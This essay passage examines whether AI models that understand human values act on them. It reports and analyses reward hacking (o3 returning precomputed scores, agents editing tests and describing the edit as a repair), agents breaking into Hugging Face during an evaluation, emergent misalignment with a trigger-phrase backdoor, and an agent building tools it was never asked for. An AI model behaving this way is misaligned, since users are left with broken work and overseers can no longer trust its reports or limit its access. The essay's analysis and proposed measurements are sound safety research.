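Language models also learn in a different order. They first train on human text, which gives them a great deal of information about what people want, and later training then shapes their conduct. A commenter on Barnett's post made a similar contrast. Under the older picture, builders had to specify what to preserve before the machine understood human values. Under the newer one, they start with parts that already represent those values and can try to point to them, though the commenter conceded that this is hard with present methods for understanding and steering networks.

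So the argument from timing is weaker for language models than for Bensinger's seed, but it still applies, because people decide what to reward and may reward the wrong things.

### GPT-4 and the cauldron

Barnett's post was about whether GPT-4, released in 2023, should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. They had often said that it would be hard to state human values in a form a machine could safely optimize. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. He drew a function U that scores outcomes and a separate process that searches for the highest-scoring action. He worried both about choosing U and about connecting it to the process correctly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", even if the formal specification fits its makers'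 intentions badly.

Barnett argues that MIRI thought two things were hard and that one now looks easier, though he doesn't claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. They can use that answer directly, unlike knowledge buried somewhere in a network. Barnett says a later model could serve as an adequate "human value function", which people could hypothetically connect to a general-purpose optimizer.

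That proposal uses a language model as the goal module. A model that judges everyday cases as well as an average person could still fail, as the hospital planner's classifier did, if a search through millions of options turned up a strange one. Barnett grants that a good value function wouldn't by itself make an AI care about maximizing it.

A year later, Barnett restated his argument as one about behavior. Around 2015, he says, many people expected builders to give an AI a specific but slightly wrong goal, which it would then pursue to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what their users mean instead. This version of the argument doesn't require a goal module, and it is the better one, though it depends heavily on how reliably models do what users mean. It also leaves open what happens when a model could score better by doing something other than what its users mean.

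Defenders answered that the cauldron story was never about machines misreading the word "fill". One reply said the difficulty was finding any ranking of outcomes that a powerful machine could maximize safely, even for a small chore. Soares's diagram fits that difficulty, but a system that doesn't maximize a ranking may not have it. The same reply considered the objection that engineers already train AI systems to do small chores safely. It suggested that defenders might then predict that this will stop working once systems make plans too complicated for people to supervise. People can test that prediction without settling whether the systems have a utility function inside.

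### Does reality bite back?

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping its preferences, which meant getting a lot right because human wishes are complicated. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be part of the machine if anyone could build one but bring it hardly any closer.

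Bensinger attributed the difference to the fact that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. Someone who reasons badly about chemistry will see experiments fail, while someone who doesn't care about human welfare may be an excellent chemist. Bensinger added that acquiring half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half, whereas general reasoning skills tend to come together.

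The commenter 1a3orn objected that training corrects errors in whatever its makers choose to score. If half of the examples reward good conduct, training corrects bad conduct as strongly as it corrects false beliefs. The feedback also becomes more detailed as the network improves, so a model that has learned not to lie can then learn the exceptions.

Both are partly right. Training can punish bad conduct whenever the scorers notice it. But after training ends, false beliefs still cause failures, while an unwanted aim may cause none that the system would detect. The CoinRun agent, for example, had no trouble reaching the end of the level without the coin. Users can complain and developers can retrain the system, but only if someone notices the problem.

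Bensinger also illustrated how a system could score well for the wrong reason. Suppose its makers want it to fill the universe with diamond, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds will help it calculate more digits, it will behave as its makers hoped.

Another commenter counted bits, much as Byrnes did for schemers, but only those needed beyond what the network already knows. Let W be everything the network has learned about the world, and let K(g | W) be the number of extra bits it takes to specify an aim g, given W. A better W makes good aims easier to specify, but bad ones become easier too. If simpler aims are more likely to result from training, and each extra bit halves the odds, what matters is the gap:

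odds of bad aim to good aim = 2^(K(good | W) − K(bad | W))

Suppose the good aim at first takes 300 bits to specify and the bad one 280. Better knowledge of the world might cut these to 30 and 10, which would leave the gap at 20 bits and the odds at about a million to one in favor of the bad aim. If the figures fall to 30 and 28 instead, the odds are only four to one. The commenter expected that the gap wouldn't necessarily shrink, but nobody has measured it in a real network, and training may not favor simple aims as strictly as these odds assume.

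Stephen McAleese, another reader, questioned whether the prediction side and the preference side are separate at all. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and they may build it from a copy of a language model. The scores then draw on whatever that language model has learned about people. Someone else asked defenders the question both sides most needed to answer, which was what evidence could distinguish a model that merely predicts human preferences from one that has them.

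### Merging and walling off

A model's knowledge of good conduct determines its output only when something in the text or its training calls for good conduct. A model that has read widely can use the same knowledge of what people want to predict what a helpful assistant would write or what a con artist would write. Critics who deny that there is any separate place for caring sometimes overlook this and conclude that understanding is enough. Loosemore comes close to this view, as did a commenter who wrote that for GPT-4, predicting preferences and fulfilling them are "basically the same thing". That is true when the model predicts a helpful assistant's reply, because the prediction is itself a helpful reply.

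Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat caring as separate from knowing and conclude that understanding is irrelevant. Yudkowsky's ball bearings example encourages this mistake, although he does say that a thing has to get into the AI before it can get into its preferences. If caring and knowing were completely separate, better understanding would not change a model's conduct, and training on that conduct would have no useful knowledge to draw on. Builders have no reason to assume that separation in a network with no known goal module.

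Bensinger defended talk of utility functions as a useful abstraction, because it is hard to discuss AI without saying that a system ranks one outcome above another. That is fair, and it doesn't commit him to the view that the system stores its goals in a register. The abstraction also doesn't imply that nothing the system learns about people can affect what it pursues.

In the same thread, Vojta Kovarik said he thinks current language models do care about our preferences, and that the hard problem is getting powerful ones to care robustly. Powerful models would have to generalize correctly, for example by not simply seeking approval, and keep caring when they push much harder toward their targets. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

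### Measuring the connection

Knowing human values means having usable information about what people want, and caring about them means steering by that information even when another outcome would score better. Neither definition depends on where anything is stored. The weights that supply the answer to a question could also guide behavior, or they could have little effect on it. People who think goals only summarize behavior and people who think goals are inner causes can both accept these definitions.

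Researchers can measure the connection by changing what the user wants and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a coding agent's program fails its automated tests, and editing the tests would make it pass. In half the trials, the user's notes show that the tests are out of date and need updating. In the other half, they show that the tests are correct and the program is wrong. The score for passing is the same in both. Then

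K = P(agent says edits are wanted | they are) − P(agent says edits are wanted | they aren't)

C = P(agent edits | edits are wanted) − P(agent edits | they aren't)

K measures how well the agent's answers track the user's wishes, and C measures how well its actions do. Suppose an agent says the user wants the tests edited in 97% of the trials where this is true and in 2% of the trials where it isn't. K is 0.95, so the agent knows what the user wants. If it edits the tests in 90% of the trials where the user wants edits and 85% of those where the user doesn't, C is only 0.05. An agent with the same K and a C of 0.9 would be using what it knows.

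A high C can still be misleading. A salesman might sell the safe car only because the couple will write a review. So researchers should repeat the trials with cues that nobody will look at the edits. If C drops sharply, the agent was using its knowledge more to control what people would see than what they would get.

### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose the tests are correct and the program has a bug. The agent can repair the program or change the tests so that the bug no longer shows. Afterwards, someone asks it whether the user wanted the tests changed.

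| What the agent does | What it says about changing the tests | What this suggests | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | The user wouldn't want it | Its knowledge may be guiding its conduct, or the repair was simply easy | Make the bug much harder to fix |
| Repairs the program | The user would be fine with it | It behaves well without this knowledge, perhaps from habit | Give it a task where the usual repair is impossible |
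| Changes the tests | The user would be fine with it | It misunderstood the user, or its answer is an excuse | Ask it to judge another agent that did the same |
| Changes the tests | The user wouldn't want it | It has the knowledge, which didn't control its conduct | Ask before it starts, or add a reminder |

The genie slogan describes the last row, but even there more than one explanation is possible. The agent may have recalled the information when asked but not used it while working, as when a person remembers an appointment only after a friend mentions it. If a one-line reminder stops the edits, the information can control what the agent does once it is in view, and the problem may be easy to fix. If the agent keeps editing right after saying that the user wouldn't want it to, the gap between what it knows and what it does is much more worrying.

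A critic who treats knowing and caring as the same thing can explain the last row only by saying that the agent didn't really understand, which is hard to maintain when the agent answered correctly. A defender who treats them as completely separate has trouble explaining the reminder's effect, because one more sentence about what the user wants should make no difference if understanding is irrelevant to conduct.

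An agent might also change the tests and then describe the work as a repair. Its knowledge of what the user wants is then affecting what it does, because the false description works only if it anticipates what the user would object to. In this case, knowledge of human values helps the agent and harms the user, and a better understanding of people would make the agent harder to catch.

Or the agent might report that it can't fix the bug. This is often the best sign, since the honest report scores lower than either alternative.

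### What o3 said about its cheating

A case very close to the table's last row has occurred. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on its tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the answer the scoring code had already computed and returned that instead. METR asked o3 ten times whether this approach fitted the user's intention, and o3 said no every time.

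The ten answers are strong evidence of knowledge, at least after the fact. They are weaker evidence of what information was active while o3 was working, and a question about intentions may have suggested to o3 that something had gone wrong. But the case is still a problem for Loosemore, because nobody gave o3 the rigid goal management system that he thinks such behavior requires, and it understood the request well enough to say that it hadn't followed it.

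METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR pointed out that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The gap probably arose because o3's knowledge of what users want guided its conduct in most situations but not where cheating was easy. The same model is unlikely to have understood users about forty times better on the software tasks.

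A newer case raises a similar worry. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Their main aim was apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Barnett could fairly reply that a 0.7% failure rate is consistent with "usually". Most of the time, o3 did what people intended, which it would not have done if its understanding had no influence on its conduct. Defenders can reply that the failures came where there was something to gain by them, and that those are the cases that test whether a system cares.

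### When narrow training spreads

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that a small change to a model's skills can also change its values, which engineers might not expect if the model kept its values separate from its skills. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or power. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

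In the study's most informative comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. This copy showed almost no misalignment. The same code had a different effect depending on what the user wanted, so the network's information about human intentions influenced what it learned from the training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding and caring are unrelated.

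The finding doesn't settle whether there is a goal module. A module would produce roughly this broad shift in conduct after narrow training, if the training had changed one component that all of the model's skills draw on. Tangled values would also produce it, if carelessness toward users in one area shares weights with ill will in others. The finding does count against the possibility that each of the model's good habits is independent of the rest. The misalignment was also inconsistent, since most answers were still harmless and the model didn't pursue any one alternative aim.

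In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its answers to other questions became misaligned only when the phrase was present, so someone who tested the model without the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

The study gives some reason for optimism. If bad conduct spreads from narrow examples, good conduct may spread too, and developers wouldn't need to cover every case separately. But the same spread makes training mistakes more serious. Developers who reward an agent for passing tests, and don't notice that it sometimes edits them, may be teaching it to behave badly outside programming too.

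### Bodies that can fail

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, told Quanta Magazine that an AI could care about its survival only if it had a body that had to maintain itself. He means an organization whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world, so that the whole can fail, though it needn't look human.

His view belongs to the enactive approach, which goes back to the neuroscientist Francisco Varela. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to let nutrients in without dissolving, so some things are good for it and others bad. On this account, value begins with the need to keep going. Language models have no such need, because nothing they write affects whether they hold together.

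Di Paolo describes a robot that could meet the requirement. Its skills would weaken when it didn't use them, but using them could make it overheat. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Di Paolo thinks a system that really cared would care about existing first and about our goals later, if at all. This conflicts with Hinton's view that survival is a subgoal.

His account does not support critics' claim that caring needs a goal module, since a cell has no register that stores "stay alive". It may well be right about what it takes for anything to matter to a system, which could be important for deciding how people ought to treat one. But it does not help answer the question about outcomes, because the agent that edits its tests leaves the user with a broken program even though it has no body at stake.

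Di Paolo's kind of caring would not make an AI safer either. His robot would care about itself, and he expects it to be less willing to do what people ask. The essay suggests that a truly autonomous AI might want to take over the world or only to talk about the weather. Caring about itself would not be enough to make an AI care about human values in the sense that matters here.

Melanie Mitchell adds an example from the writer Ted Chiang, who says that a large corporation really does pursue one goal, whatever the consequences. Its employees have bodies and cares of their own and may know exactly whom it harms, but the corporation can still pursue profit in ways that few of them would choose.

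### The genie coefficient

Measuring whether AI systems do what people mean is also a practical problem. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) propose a score for the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did. They would judge the gap by how a reasonable person would have understood the request.

They describe two kinds of bad genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, gets the request wrong, for example by buying a coffee plantation when someone wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie gets the request right but does harm in carrying it out, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. The programmer Simon Willison ran into a mild real case with Anthropic's Fable. He asked it to track down a stray scroll bar. It found the bug, but it also wrote its own screenshot tools and set up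 a web server that he hadn't asked for.

The score concerns behavior, so it would work equally well for systems with and without a goal module. Schneier and Raghavan also want to score the whole system, including the software that gives the model its tools and permissions, and to run the same model with more and less freedom to act. This should show which restrictions help. They would set traps, such as shortcuts that satisfy the wording of a request but that a reasonable person would refuse to take. They would also include tasks that nobody can complete honestly, to see whether an agent admits it can't complete them.

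Schneier and Raghavan would weight failures by the harm done. Suppose one agent misbehaves on 5 tasks out of 100 and costs the user $10 each time, while another misbehaves once and costs the user $5,000. Counting failures makes the second agent look better, although it did a hundred times as much damage. They would also guard against agents that score well by refusing everything or asking the user too many questions.

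A commenter on Schneier's blog compared tests that use real temptations to leaving a loaded gun on the floor with a toddler, and doubted that the tests could be contained. After the Hugging Face incident, that is a reasonable objection to how people run these tests, but without testing, users would be left to discover the same behavior themselves.

The coefficient alone wouldn't distinguish a system that misunderstands people from one that understands them and goes ahead anyway. The difference between the two genies is similar but not the same. An agent may buy the plantation knowing that its user wanted a cup, or hack the airline because it thinks the user wants the seat by any means. Testers could separate the cases by also asking the system, before and after each task, what the user would say about the shortcut. A system that often predicts the objection and takes the shortcut anyway needs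 a different fix from one that never predicts it.
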